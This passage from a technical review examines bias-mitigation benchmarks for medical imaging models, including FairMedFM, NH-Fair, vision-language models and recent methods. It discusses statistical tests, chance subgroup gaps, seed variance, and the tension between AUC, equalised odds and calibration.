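MEDFAIR mostly tested small networks, each trained for a single task. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, and adapt it to their own data. *FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 of these models on 17 medical datasets. Eleven of the models classify images, and the other nine perform segmentation, which means outlining an organ or a lesion.

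In classification, the models' AUC gap between men and women averaged more than 0.05. For segmentation, the benchmark uses the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of their areas. Two models had Dice gaps of up to 10 percentage points.

Whether the AUC was higher for women or men depended more on the dataset than on the model. On MIMIC-CXR and a Brazilian collection of retina photographs, it was generally higher for women across models, while on two glaucoma datasets from Harvard it was higher for men. This suggests that the gap comes mainly from the datasets, because bias from pretraining would tend to make a model favour the same sex on all of them. The datasets may differ between the sexes in image quality, for example, or in how advanced the disease was. A hospital may therefore be unable to remove such a gap by switching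 to another pretrained model.

How a hospital uses a model can still affect fairness. Segmentation models need a prompt that shows them where to look, and they tended to be fairer with a box or five points than with a single point. General-purpose segmentation models also balanced fairness and accuracy better than those built for medicine.

Jin and colleagues then added three mitigation methods while adapting the classification models. They first tried linear probing, which freezes the network and trains only a new final layer. The difference in AUC between the sexes was about 0.005, and no mitigation method changed it by more than 0.001. They also tried LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed but trains small additional matrices throughout the network. LoRA raised the AUC from 0.761 to 0.825 and widened the difference between the sexes to 0.020. The table shows how the mitigation methods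 affected the LoRA models, averaged over MIMIC-CXR, the skin images in HAM10000 and a set of glaucoma images.

| Training | AUC, women | AUC, men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.833 | 0.813 | 0.020 |
| LoRA with GroupDRO | 0.800 | 0.787 | 0.012 |
| LoRA with LAFTR (adversarial) | 0.801 | 0.807 | 0.006 |
| LoRA with resampling | 0.843 | 0.825 | 0.019 |

GroupDRO and LAFTR levelled down, reducing the difference in AUC between women and men by lowering the AUC for both. Resampling raised both AUCs by about 0.01 and left the difference almost unchanged. Resampling would rank first by max-min fairness, and LAFTR by group fairness.

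These averages are also weak evidence about fairness within any one dataset. Each difference in the table compares the average for women with the average for men, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. A model that favoured women by 0.04 on X-rays and men by 0.04 on glaucoma images would show no difference on average. Results do favour women on some datasets and men on others, so the gaps within individual datasets could be much larger than those in the table.

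For segmentation, the choice of mitigation method mattered less than ordinary fine-tuning. On HAM10000, the best result without fine-tuning was a Dice score of 83.6% with a gap of 1.7 points between men and women. Fine-tuning raised the score to 90.9% and narrowed the gap to 0.1 points. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, weighting errors by subgroup reduced the gap to 0.02 points, while resampling widened it slightly. Tailoring the model to each subgroup lowered the score to 88.9% and brought back most of the original gap.

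### Tuned baselines and data augmentation

Researchers outside medicine had also built benchmarks, mostly with tabular data. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2019) found that results were sensitive to preprocessing and to the split between training and test data. *FFB* (Han and colleagues, 2024) compared methods that act during training and found that some popular fairness datasets do not consistently show bias. *ABCFair* (Defrance and colleagues, 2024) compared methods that act before, during or after training, and included a dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. Tan and colleagues object that FFB tests mainly older methods with too little tuning, and that ABCFair uses fixed settings and only tabular data.

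The NH-Fair benchmark shows the current state of this work. It covers seven image datasets, two of them medical, and took more than 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. The table gives the results of all the methods on the two medical datasets, which both involve detecting malignant skin lesions. Each number is an average over five runs.

| Method | HAM10000: AUC | Worst group | Gap | Fitzpatrick17k: AUC | Worst group | Gap |
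|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.884 | 0.847 | 0.041 | 0.897 | 0.884 | 0.029 |
| RandAugment | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.050 | 0.913 | 0.902 | 0.025 |
| Mixup | 0.865 | 0.823 | 0.041 | 0.906 | 0.894 | 0.024 |
| Resampling | 0.878 | 0.848 | 0.035 | 0.908 | 0.890 | 0.036 |
| Bias Mimicking | 0.895 | 0.865 | 0.030 | 0.910 | 0.899 | 0.023 |
| FIS | 0.860 | 0.830 | 0.031 | 0.883 | 0.870 | 0.031 |
| Separate classifiers | 0.879 | 0.840 | 0.052 | 0.896 | 0.885 | 0.026 |
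| LAFTR | 0.867 | 0.817 | 0.062 | 0.910 | 0.897 | 0.029 |
| FSCL | 0.894 | 0.859 | 0.037 | 0.907 | 0.898 | 0.022 |
| GapReg | 0.850 | 0.826 | 0.031 | 0.896 | 0.885 | 0.018 |
| MCDP | 0.830 | 0.803 | 0.031 | 0.917 | 0.905 | 0.029 |
| GroupDRO | 0.877 | 0.840 | 0.050 | 0.907 | 0.901 | 0.019 |
| DFR | 0.871 | 0.825 | 0.053 | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.029 |
| OxonFair | 0.885 | 0.838 | 0.055 | 0.896 | 0.884 | 0.031 |

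The rankings differ sharply between the two datasets, even though the diagnosis is the same. MCDP, which adds a fairness penalty, had the lowest overall and worst-group AUC on HAM10000 and the highest on Fitzpatrick17k. Twelve of the 13 methods had a higher worst-group AUC than ERM on Fitzpatrick17k, some only barely, but only three did on HAM10000. Two papers testing the same method could easily reach opposite conclusions if one used HAM10000 and the other used Fitzpatrick17k.

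Methods often narrowed the gap without improving performance for the worst-off group. On HAM10000, six methods narrowed the gap, but three of them (FIS, GapReg and MCDP) also lowered worst-group AUC by 0.02 to 0.04.

Across all seven datasets, no method came first on every measure. RandAugment, which randomly alters the training images, had the best average rank for overall performance and for the worst-served group. GroupDRO ranked first for the performance gap, and MCDP ranked first for equalised odds. ERM came fifth for overall performance and fourth for both the worst-served group and the gap. Tan and colleagues conclude that most methods do not reliably outperform a well-tuned ERM, and they recommend trying augmentation before any specialised fairness method.

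Augmentation is attractive because it is simple and needs no subgroup labels. It also makes training images harder to memorise, which may help small subgroups in particular. On Fitzpatrick17k, RandAugment raised overall AUC by 0.016 and worst-group AUC by 0.018, and it slightly narrowed the gap. On HAM10000, however, only the better-served age group benefited, so the gap grew from 0.041 to 0.050.

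On the two medical datasets alone, the evidence is stronger for FSCL and Bias Mimicking, which resamples the data so that each diagnosis has the same mix of subgroups. They were the only methods to improve overall AUC, worst-group AUC and the gap on both datasets. Their gains in worst-group AUC were between 0.012 and 0.018, which is within the usual variation between individual runs on HAM10000. Both also scored slightly worse than ERM on equalised odds on HAM10000. They deserve further tests on medical data, but results from two skin datasets are not enough to show that they work in general.

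On HAM10000, MCDP and OxonFair, which adjusts a trained model's decisions to meet a fairness target, both scored above 0.99 out of 1 for equalised odds and flagged almost the same share of patients in each age group. These results could come from models that flag very few patients, because only 14% of the images show malignant lesions and a model that flagged nobody would score perfectly on both measures. The equalised-odds score for ERM, the baseline, is 0.868 in one of the paper's tables and 0.882 in another. RandAugment scored 0.884, so its advantage over ERM almost disappears if the second value is correct.

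Success on non-medical images did not reliably predict success on medical ones. DFR, which retrains a model's last layer on balanced data, raised worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds photographs from 84.2% to 89.1% but lowered worst-group AUC on HAM10000 from 0.847 to 0.825. Tan and colleagues suspect that a misleading background is easier to correct for than differences between groups of people. They advise against relying on datasets like Waterbirds to judge fairness methods.

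### Models that combine images and text

Vision-language models learn from images and text together. They can attempt a diagnosis without training on the medical dataset being tested. Researchers call this zero-shot use. Tan and colleagues tested two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, by measuring whether an image matched a description of the positive or the negative diagnosis more closely. They also tested two methods for reducing bias in CLIP.

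| Model | HAM10000: AUC | Gap | Fitzpatrick17k: AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.884 | 0.041 | 0.897 | 0.029 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.389 | 0.069 | 0.671 | 0.037 |
| CLIP | 0.522 | 0.041 | 0.699 | 0.023 |
| CLIP with FairerCLIP | 0.519 | 0.031 | 0.698 | 0.025 |
| CLIP with SFID | 0.525 | 0.022 | 0.694 | 0.047 |

None of these models is accurate enough for diagnosis. On HAM10000, CLIP was barely better than chance, and BLIP-2 was worse than chance. With SFID, CLIP's gap was about half of ERM's, but only because CLIP performed almost equally badly on both age groups. On Fitzpatrick17k, SFID doubled CLIP's gap.

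Tan and colleagues also tested larger models that answer questions about images, including Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Scout. They did not score these models on the medical datasets, because the models answer yes or no and do not give the calibrated probabilities that the study used to compute AUC. On the five other datasets, larger versions were usually more accurate but not reliably fairer. For Gemma 3, the average accuracy gap fell from 10.5 points with 4 billion parameters to 3.2 with 27 billion, while LLaVA-1.6's gap grew from 3.9 points with 7 billion to 7.3 with 34 billion. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

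Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, tested whether a few examples in the prompt could make glaucoma diagnoses from medical images fairer without further training. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and measured accuracy instead of AUC. Their method, FADS, selects eight labelled examples that resemble the new patient's image and are balanced by diagnosis and by one sensitive attribute. The table shows the accuracy gap for each attribute in percentage points.

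| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Gap by sex | Gap by race | Gap by ethnicity | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 5.1 | 11.3 | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Random | 65.0% | 4.1 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| Most similar | 65.3% | 3.2 | 4.2 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| FADS | 66.4% | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

Most of the improvement came from including examples at all. Randomly chosen examples reduced the average gap by 3.8 points, and FADS reduced it by only another 0.3. FADS also had a wider gap by race than random selection. A later table gives the same figures for FADS that the main table gives for the most similar examples, so at least one of the tables must be wrong. The small advantage of balanced examples therefore needs confirmation.

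### Recent methods that report gains

Three papers from 2026 report larger improvements on medical data. None of the five large comparisons includes their methods, so the evidence comes from the methods' developers.

*OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2026) is a method for correcting bias when datasets are small. Correcting bias requires patients who were not in the training set, but holding patients back leaves fewer to train on. OxEnsemble uses the same patients for both purposes by training 21 small classifiers on top of one frozen, pretrained network, each with a different part of the data left out. It then uses the left-out part to adjust that classifier's decisions until, for example, the classifier finds at least 70% of sick patients in every subgroup. The classifiers make the final diagnosis by majority vote.

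Voting helps only if the classifiers are right more often than not. If three classifiers each find 70% of the sick patients in a subgroup and make independent errors, their majority vote finds 78%. If each finds only 40%, the vote finds 35%. The method therefore sets the minimum above 50%. The classifiers share a network, however, so their errors are not independent and the gain from voting is likely to be smaller.

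The paper's main measure, FairAUC, is an average of accuracies rather than an AUC. Each accuracy is the best a method can reach while every subgroup meets a minimum true positive rate, and the minimum varies from 50% to 100%. On HAM10000, OxEnsemble scored 71.1% and ERM 65.7%. Two simpler ensembles scored 69.2% and 69.8%, so voting alone explains most of the gain. On Fitzpatrick17k, OxEnsemble scored 67.7%, compared with 51.3% for ERM and at most 58.9% for the simpler ensembles. The fairness constraints therefore seem to matter more on Fitzpatrick17k, where the subgroup with the darkest skin is very small.

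NH-Fair offers only indirect evidence about OxEnsemble because it tests OxonFair, the earlier tool that OxEnsemble uses to adjust each classifier. Rystrøm and colleagues found that OxonFair also outperformed ERM on HAM10000, with a FairAUC of 67.9%. In NH-Fair, OxonFair had a lower worst-group AUC than ERM on the same dataset and a wider gap between groups. These results are compatible because OxonFair is designed to control decisions, not to rank patients better. However, they show that OxEnsemble's lead may not appear in a benchmark that uses AUC. The two studies also divide patients into different age groups.

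The same difference in measures helps explain the gains reported by Kurian and colleagues, whose penalty targets the subgroups with the most extreme predicted risks. Besides the retina experiments, they trained a network to recognise three findings in 82,282 MIMIC-CXR images. The table shows the average equalised-odds disparity across age, race and sex.

| Method | Disparity | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
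| Ordinary training | 0.254 | 0 |
| FairBatch (adjusts the mix of patients in each batch) | 0.195 | −0.009 |
| FaMI (removes information about the attributes) | 0.165 | −0.022 |
| GroupDRO | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| JTT | 0.156 | −0.015 |
| Adversarial training | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| Kurian and colleagues' penalty | 0.127 | −0.007 |

The new penalty halved the disparity and slightly lowered AUC. But all the other methods reduced the disparity too, including GroupDRO and JTT, which had failed on chest X-rays in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Ordinary training ranked last on equalised odds but first on overall AUC, so ranking the methods by overall AUC would reverse the conclusion. The shared learning rate is a concern here too.

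*FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) extends bias mitigation to models that write radiology reports. As in adversarial training, a penalty pushes the model to remove information about the patient's age, race and sex from its internal representation. The method trains the model together with a small classifier that detects this information. In an experiment on age, training the two together produced better reports, and a better balance between quality and fairness, than training the classifier first and then freezing it.

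The paper ranks models by an equity-scaled score, which divides a model's overall score by 1 plus the gap between its scores for the best-served and worst-served subgroups. FairLLaVA had the best result on seven of 12 such scores for MIMIC-CXR. However, a weak model with a small gap can outrank a stronger model with a larger one. On GREEN, a measure of clinically significant errors in which higher is better, Qwen2.5 scored 16.1 overall and FairLLaVA scored 34.3. After scaling by the race gap, Qwen2.5 scored 5.6 and FairLLaVA scored 3.1.

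The table gives the raw figures, which are easier to interpret, for FairLLaVA and LLaVA-Rad, the strongest existing model in the study. RadGraph-F1 measures how well the findings in a generated report, and the relations between them, match those in the radiologist's report.

| Measure | RadGraph-F1, LLaVA-Rad | RadGraph-F1, FairLLaVA | GREEN, LLaVA-Rad | GREEN, FairLLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 29.8 | 28.5 | 35.8 | 34.3 |
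| Gap by race | 6.2 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Gap by age | 20.0 | 5.6 | 16.9 | 12.3 |
| Gap by sex | 2.2 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

FairLLaVA narrowed five of these six gaps but lowered overall quality by between 1 and 2 points. The sixth, the race gap in clinically significant errors, grew by 2 points. On PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection, overall quality rose slightly, but the age gap in GREEN fell only from 31.5 to 30.5. Bhosale and colleagues also found wide confidence intervals for the equity-scaled scores, because each score depends on the two most extreme subgroups, some of which are small.

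## Whether the tests could have detected a better method

Neither MEDFAIR nor NH-Fair found a method significantly better than ERM on overall performance, worst-group performance or the gap between groups. Either no method is better, or the benchmarks have too few datasets to detect one that is.

### The Friedman and Nemenyi tests

Zong and colleagues follow the procedure that Demšar recommended in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006), and Tan and colleagues use the same tests. With *k* methods and *N* datasets, the procedure has four steps:

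1. Rank the methods on each dataset, from 1 for the best to *k* for the worst. Tied methods share the average of their ranks.
2. Average each method's ranks over the datasets to get R.
3. Apply the Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks differ more than they would if every order were equally likely.
4. If they do, apply the Nemenyi test, which compares every pair of methods.

The Friedman statistic is:

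[12N / (k(k + 1))] · Σ (R − (k + 1)/2)²

The sum runs over the methods, and (k + 1)/2 is the average rank each would have by chance. For worst-group AUC in MEDFAIR, the statistic is about 42. If the 11 methods were ranked at random, the statistic would average 10 and exceed 18.3 only 5% of the time, so the methods do differ. For the AUC gap, the statistic is about 7, so MEDFAIR's ranking of methods by gap looks no different from a random order.

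In the Nemenyi test, two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least this far apart:

critical difference = q · √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

The value of *q* comes from a table and grows with the number of methods. Eleven methods form 55 pairs, and testing each pair separately at the 5% level would produce about three false positives on average if all the methods were equally good.

### The lead each benchmark required

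The table applies the formula to worst-group results. Each method's lead is measured against ERM, and each selection rule's lead is measured against choosing the model with the best overall AUC. The last column gives the lead a method would have if it came first every time and the baseline's average rank stayed the same.

| Comparison | k | N | q | Lead needed | Largest lead found | Largest possible lead |
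|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDFAIR, methods | 11 | 18 | 3.22 | 3.56 | 2.33 (SWAD) | 4.12 |
| MEDFAIR, selection rules | 3 | 18 | 2.34 | 0.78 | 1.04 (minimax) | 1.53 |
| NH-Fair, methods | 13 | 7 | 3.31 | 6.90 | 2.8 (RandAugment) | 5.0 |

In NH-Fair, no method could have passed the test. ERM's average rank is about 6, so even a method that ranked first on all seven datasets would lead it by only about 5, less than the required 6.9. The same is true for overall performance and for the gap.

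In MEDFAIR, ERM's average rank for overall AUC is 4.63, so for the test to detect that a method is better, the method would have to rank first on 17 of the 18 pairings of dataset and attribute and at least second on the other. The ten datasets would give 20 pairings, but the raw results omit the two for the smallest set of brain scans. With all 20, the required lead in average rank would be 3.4.

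Minimax selection passed the test in MEDFAIR and no mitigation method did. The required leads of 0.78 and 3.56 are not directly comparable, because ranks run from 1 to 3 in one test and from 1 to 11 in the other. Dividing each observed lead by its test's square-root term gives a score that has to reach *q*. SWAD scores 2.1, below the 3.22 required with 11 methods. Minimax selection scores 3.1, which passes at its own *q* of 2.34 but would have narrowly failed at 3.22.

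The raw worst-group AUC results for the two comparisons are more alike than their verdicts suggest. Minimax selection beat selection by overall AUC on 14 of the 18 pairings, with an average gain of 0.011. SWAD also beat ERM on 14, with an average gain of 0.019. SWAD's lead in rank is less convincing because the Nemenyi test also depends on how the other methods rank. On the brain scans compared by age, ERM came first and SWAD eighth, and that seven-rank loss cancels several narrow wins.

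A sign test, which counts only wins and losses, gives p = 0.03 for both results. If neither option were better, a record at least as lopsided as 14 to 4 would occur 3% of the time. Neither result remains significant after a simple correction for the number of comparisons, ten for the methods and three for the rules. The conclusion that the selection rule matters and the algorithms do not is therefore partly a result of the tests used.

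### What a rank test leaves out

Two methods can differ even when a test finds no significant difference between them. In MEDFAIR, ERM does not differ significantly from SWAD, the best-ranked method for worst-group AUC, or from EnD, the worst-ranked. But SWAD leads EnD by 5.4 ranks, which is significant, so ERM must differ from at least one of them.

Ranks also discard the size of each difference. On MIMIC-CXR compared by sex, the methods ranked second to eighth have worst-group AUCs within 0.004 of each other. On PAPILA compared by age, SWAD leads the second-placed method by 0.056, which counts as one rank, just as a lead of 0.0001 would.

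The formula also assumes that the *N* results are independent, but MEDFAIR counts CheXpert three times, once each for age, sex and race. Neither ERM nor SWAD uses the attribute in training, so their models hardly change across the three. SWAD's overall AUC is 0.888 in all three cases, and ERM's is between 0.879 and 0.881. SWAD's three wins are therefore close to one win counted three times. If *N* is the number of datasets, nine, the required lead rises to 5.0, which no method could have reached against ERM.

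### Why a demanding test is still useful

Zong and colleagues want to support the general claim that one method works better than another for medical imaging. Good results on one or two datasets are not enough, because a method may happen to suit those datasets. A method worth recommending to any hospital should outperform the alternatives on most datasets, including ones its developers did not choose.

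Ignoring the size of differences also has an advantage, because it limits how much one unreliable result can influence a rank test. SWAD's largest gain in worst-group AUC, 0.13, is on PAPILA with patients grouped by age, where the test data include very few sick patients. In an average of raw gains, this unreliable result would have more influence than all the gains on the large chest X-ray collections combined.

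Mitigation methods also have drawbacks, such as extra computing or the need to collect patients' attributes, so it is reasonable to ask their developers for evidence of a benefit. If a test fails to detect a benefit, they have not yet provided that evidence, but the benefit may still exist.

### Gaps that appear by chance

Even a perfectly fair model will usually show a gap on a small test set. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measured AUC, depends on the true AUC *A*, the number of sick patients *m* and the number of healthy patients *n*:

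SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

Suppose each of two subgroups has 10 sick and 20 healthy patients, and the true AUC is 0.80 in both. The numerator is 0.16 + 0.24 + 1.35 = 1.75. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.09 for each measured AUC. The difference between the two measured AUCs has a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the average gap is about 0.11, even though the model performs equally well in both groups.

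The table applies this calculation to MEDFAIR's test sets, again assuming a true AUC of 0.80 in both subgroups. The numbers of sick patients are estimates based on each dataset's size and make-up, and they refer to images or scans rather than people.

| Test set | Sick, by subgroup | Average gap by chance | ERM's measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, by sex | 12,120 and 10,130 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
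| HAM10000, by sex | 91 and 53 | 0.04 | 0.033 |
| OL3I, by sex | 18 and 17 | 0.07 | 0.086 |
| COVID-CT-MD, by age | 25 and 9 | 0.10 | 0.089 |
| PAPILA, by age | 14 and 3 | 0.14 | 0.249 |

Only the first gap, at about three standard deviations, is clearly larger than chance would produce. Even that figure is a little too high, because some patients have several X-rays in the collection. The other four gaps could come from models that serve both groups equally well, or from models with a real gap that the test set is too small to confirm.

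Even a large dataset can give imprecise measurements if it has few positive cases. OL3I has 8,139 scans, but its test set contains only about 35 from patients who develop heart disease. In PAPILA, about three test photographs and only one or two validation photographs show glaucoma in a patient under 60. If the model ranked one of those test photographs last instead of first, the AUC for younger patients would fall by about 0.33.

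A maximum-minus-minimum gap is also biased upwards. Because the gap is never negative, chance errors in either direction make equal groups look unequal, whereas errors in a signed difference cancel out on average. The bias grows with the number of subgroups, because more groups give more chances of an extreme result. With 10 sick and 20 healthy patients in each group and a true AUC of 0.80 in every group, the average gap is 0.11 for two groups, 0.16 for three and 0.22 for five. The lowest of the five AUCs would average about 0.69. A model can therefore seem less fair by age than by sex only because the researchers compared five age bands but two sexes.

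Averaging the gaps from several training runs does not remove this bias, since no gap can be negative. Averaging each subgroup's AUC over the runs before subtracting is better. Even then, the error from the choice of test patients remains if every run uses the same ones.

### How much the random seed matters

Training adds a second source of chance. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks on US census data and on features from the CelebA photographs, 50 times per setting, changing only the random seed. They measured fairness as the average of the gaps between men and women in true positive rate and false positive rate. This average varied widely between runs, while overall performance varied much less. Three bias mitigation methods, including reweighting, did not remove the variation.

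They then separated the seed's effect on the network's starting weights from its effect on the order of the training examples, which changes on every pass through the data. Fairness scores rose and fell together during training when runs had the same order but different starting weights, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was only 0.04 when runs had the same starting weights but different orders. The order of the data therefore caused most of the variation.

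Predictions were least stable for the smallest subgroups. In the income task, high-earning women were the rarest combination of sex and label, and the share whose prediction changed at least once late in training was almost twice as high as in any other group. A medical equivalent would be the sick patients in a small subgroup, whose predictions determine that subgroup's true positive rate.

The most recent training examples had the largest effect. Ganesh and colleagues trained finished networks for one more pass, ordering the data so that the last batches had equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. This alone made the networks about as fair as established mitigation methods did. A benchmark that stops training at an arbitrary point may therefore measure the effect of the last few batches as much as the effect of the method.

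The researchers suggest a way to estimate this variation with less computation. A developer can measure fairness after each of the last 50 passes through the training data in a single run, instead of training 50 networks. In their tests, the spread of scores within one run closely matched the spread across 200 runs. However, they used small networks, trained for 300 passes, and kept the division into training and test data fixed. The shortcut may work less well for large image networks whose training stops early, and it doesn't measure how scores vary with the choice of test patients.

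Ganesh and colleagues also cite a study of clinical text by Amir and colleagues, in which the improvements from bias mitigation were no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for randomness in training.

NH-Fair's repeated runs show that random variation can hide differences between methods on medical images. On HAM10000, ERM's gap between age groups averages 0.041 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.021. The standard deviation is 0.003 on CelebA, which has 20 times as many images. Bias Mimicking has the smallest gap on HAM10000 in the benchmark's main comparison, 0.030, but its advantage over ERM is only about one standard error of the difference. If both methods varied as much as ERM does, reliably detecting a true difference of 0.01 would take nearly 70 runs of each.

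Five runs are enough to detect large effects. The fairness penalty MCDP lowered overall AUC on HAM10000 by 0.054, more than four times the standard error, so the loss is very unlikely to be due to the choice of random seeds.

### Designs that could give clearer answers

A benchmark can gain statistical power by making fewer comparisons. Testing whether any method in MEDFAIR beats ERM takes 10 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 55. Correcting for only the 10 comparisons with ERM lowers the required lead from 3.56 ranks to about 3.1, but SWAD's lead of 2.33 is still too small. For studies that need to compare every pair, García and Herrera (2008) describe more powerful procedures than the Nemenyi test.

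Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods. It ranks the differences between them on each dataset by size, so a large win counts for more than a narrow one and other methods have no influence. For SWAD against ERM on worst-group AUC, the test gives p = 0.08 over the 18 pairings, and just over 0.05 with one average per dataset. In NH-Fair, RandAugment has higher average overall performance than ERM on all seven datasets, which gives p = 0.016. These figures don't confirm that either method is better than ERM, because both methods stood out only after the results were known. A new study that named one of them in advance could use this test without correcting for the others.

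Bootstrap intervals suit a comparison within one dataset. The researcher draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, then recomputes the difference between two methods on that sample. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Because both methods are tested on the same patients each time, much of the chance error cancels out. The researcher should draw patients rather than images, since two photographs of one person are not independent evidence. Bootstrapping can't make up for the lack of data in a tiny subgroup. With three sick images among 36, about 4% of samples would contain no sick images, and the rest would only reuse the same three.

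To show that two methods perform about equally, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide how large a difference would matter, for example 0.02 in worst-group AUC, and can claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.02 and 0.02. For SWAD against ERM, the interval across MEDFAIR's 18 pairings runs from about −0.01 to 0.05, even if the pairings are treated as independent. The data therefore don't show that SWAD is better than ERM or that the two are equivalent, and SWAD could still be better by enough to matter.

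More runs reduce the noise from random seeds, and more test patients reduce the noise in subgroup results, but a general claim also needs more datasets. If the leads in rank stayed the same, the Nemenyi test would need about 42 pairings to confirm SWAD's advantage in worst-group AUC and about 34 datasets to confirm RandAugment's advantage in overall performance.

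## How the choice of metric and test labels changes the ranking

More datasets and runs make a ranking more certain, but researchers still have to choose which metric to rank by. For the skin images in HAM10000, Tan and colleagues report five metrics. Three are overall AUC, worst-group AUC and the AUC gap. The other two, equalised odds and demographic parity, are calculated from the model's yes-or-no decisions. The demographic parity score is 1 minus the difference between the groups in the share of patients flagged. The table shows six of the 14 methods, with their ranks among all 14 in brackets.

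| Method | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC | AUC gap | Equalised odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias Mimicking | 0.895 (1) | 0.865 (1) | 0.030 (1) | 0.857 (12) | 0.784 (12) |
| FSCL | 0.894 (2) | 0.859 (2) | 0.037 (6) | 0.846 (13) | 0.776 (13) |
| OxonFair | 0.885 (4) | 0.838 (8) | 0.055 (13) | 0.993 (2) | 0.993 (2) |
| ERM | 0.884 (5) | 0.847 (4=) | 0.041 (7) | 0.868 (11) | 0.815 (11) |
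| GapReg | 0.850 (13) | 0.826 (10) | 0.031 (2) | 0.982 (3) | 0.967 (3) |
| MCDP | 0.830 (14) | 0.803 (14) | 0.031 (3) | 0.995 (1) | 0.996 (1) |

Bias Mimicking ranks first on overall AUC, worst-group AUC and the AUC gap, but twelfth on equalised odds and demographic parity. MCDP ranks first on those last two measures and last on overall and worst-group AUC. Across all 14 methods, the rank correlation between overall AUC and equalised odds is −0.69, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. On Fitzpatrick17k, the other skin dataset, the correlation is close to zero. There, MCDP ranks first on overall and worst-group AUC, GapReg on the AUC gap, and OxonFair on equalised odds and demographic parity.

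A rough calculation adds to the suspicion that MCDP's near-perfect scores on HAM10000 come from a model that flags very few patients. When two groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate:

difference in share flagged = (true positive rate − false positive rate) · difference in disease rate

Malignant lesions are more common in older people. Suppose that 25% of the older group and 10% of the younger group have one, which would fit the dataset's overall rate of 14%. The shares of the two groups that MCDP flags differ by only 0.4 points, so its true positive rate would be about 3 points above its false positive rate, or at most 8 points if the small remaining differences in error rates all point the same way. It would therefore flag sick patients hardly more often than healthy ones, even though its scores do separate the two, with an AUC of 0.830.

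### What the AUC leaves out

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores within a group. Suppose scores follow bell curves of equal width, and sick patients in each group score 1.5 standard deviations above healthy ones on average. Suppose also that everyone in group B scores half a standard deviation lower than a similar patient in group A. The AUC is 0.86 in both groups. With a single cut-off for both groups, halfway between the sick and healthy averages of group A, the true positive rate is 77% in group A and 60% in group B, and the false positive rates are 23% and 11%.

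*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) distinguishes threshold-based criteria, which apply to decisions, from threshold-free criteria, which apply to the predicted risks. Under threshold-free equalised odds, the groups have the same error rates at every cut-off, and therefore identical ROC curves (the true positive rate plotted against the false positive rate). Identical curves do not guarantee equal error rates at a shared cut-off, because the groups can reach the same point on the curve at different cut-offs.

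Chest X-rays show the same pattern. The ERM network of Zhang and colleagues had a similar AUC for Black and white patients, but at a fixed cut-off it had higher recall and lower specificity for Black patients. Because the label is "no finding", the network correctly cleared a larger share of healthy Black patients than of healthy white patients, but it also wrongly cleared a larger share of sick Black patients. Whether the network counts as fair therefore depends on whether it is judged by its AUC gap or by missed disease. Zhang and colleagues add that deciding which group is worse off in such a case requires weighing the two kinds of error.

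*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) attributes such differences to the shared decision threshold. It cites two earlier chest X-ray studies in which racial groups had similar ROC curves or AUCs but different error rates at a single threshold. Both studies used one type of network and one or two labels, so they don't show how general the pattern is. For rare findings, *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) argues that ranking metrics are not enough. It recommends that researchers also report how many cases each subgroup has, how many the model misses, how uncertain those figures are, and how they chose the threshold.

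### Calibration against equalised odds

A perfectly calibrated model can have very unequal error rates between groups. Suppose that, in both groups, patients with a shadow on their scan have an 80% risk of disease and patients without one have a 20% risk. The model outputs these exact risks and flags everyone with a shadow.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a shadow | 500 | 200 |
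| Patients without a shadow | 500 | 800 |
| Sick patients | 500 | 320 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.72 |

A shadow means the same thing in both groups, but half of the sick patients in group B have no shadow, so the model misses them. To equalise the error rates with as few errors as possible, a clinic would have to ignore the shadows of a random 32% of group A's patients who have one and flag a random 8% of group B's patients who don't. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 54% and a false positive rate of 14%. Group A would lose 130 correct diagnoses, while group B would gain 13 and have 52 more false alarms. A flag would also no longer mean the same thing in both groups, since 80% of the flagged patients in group A would be sick, but only 65% in group B.

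Net benefit, a measure from decision theory, is the number of correct detections minus a weighted number of false alarms. The weight depends on the cut-off and is 1 at a cut-off of 50%. Equalising the error rates causes levelling down, where both groups lose net benefit. It falls from 300 to 203 in group A and from 120 to 81 in group B.

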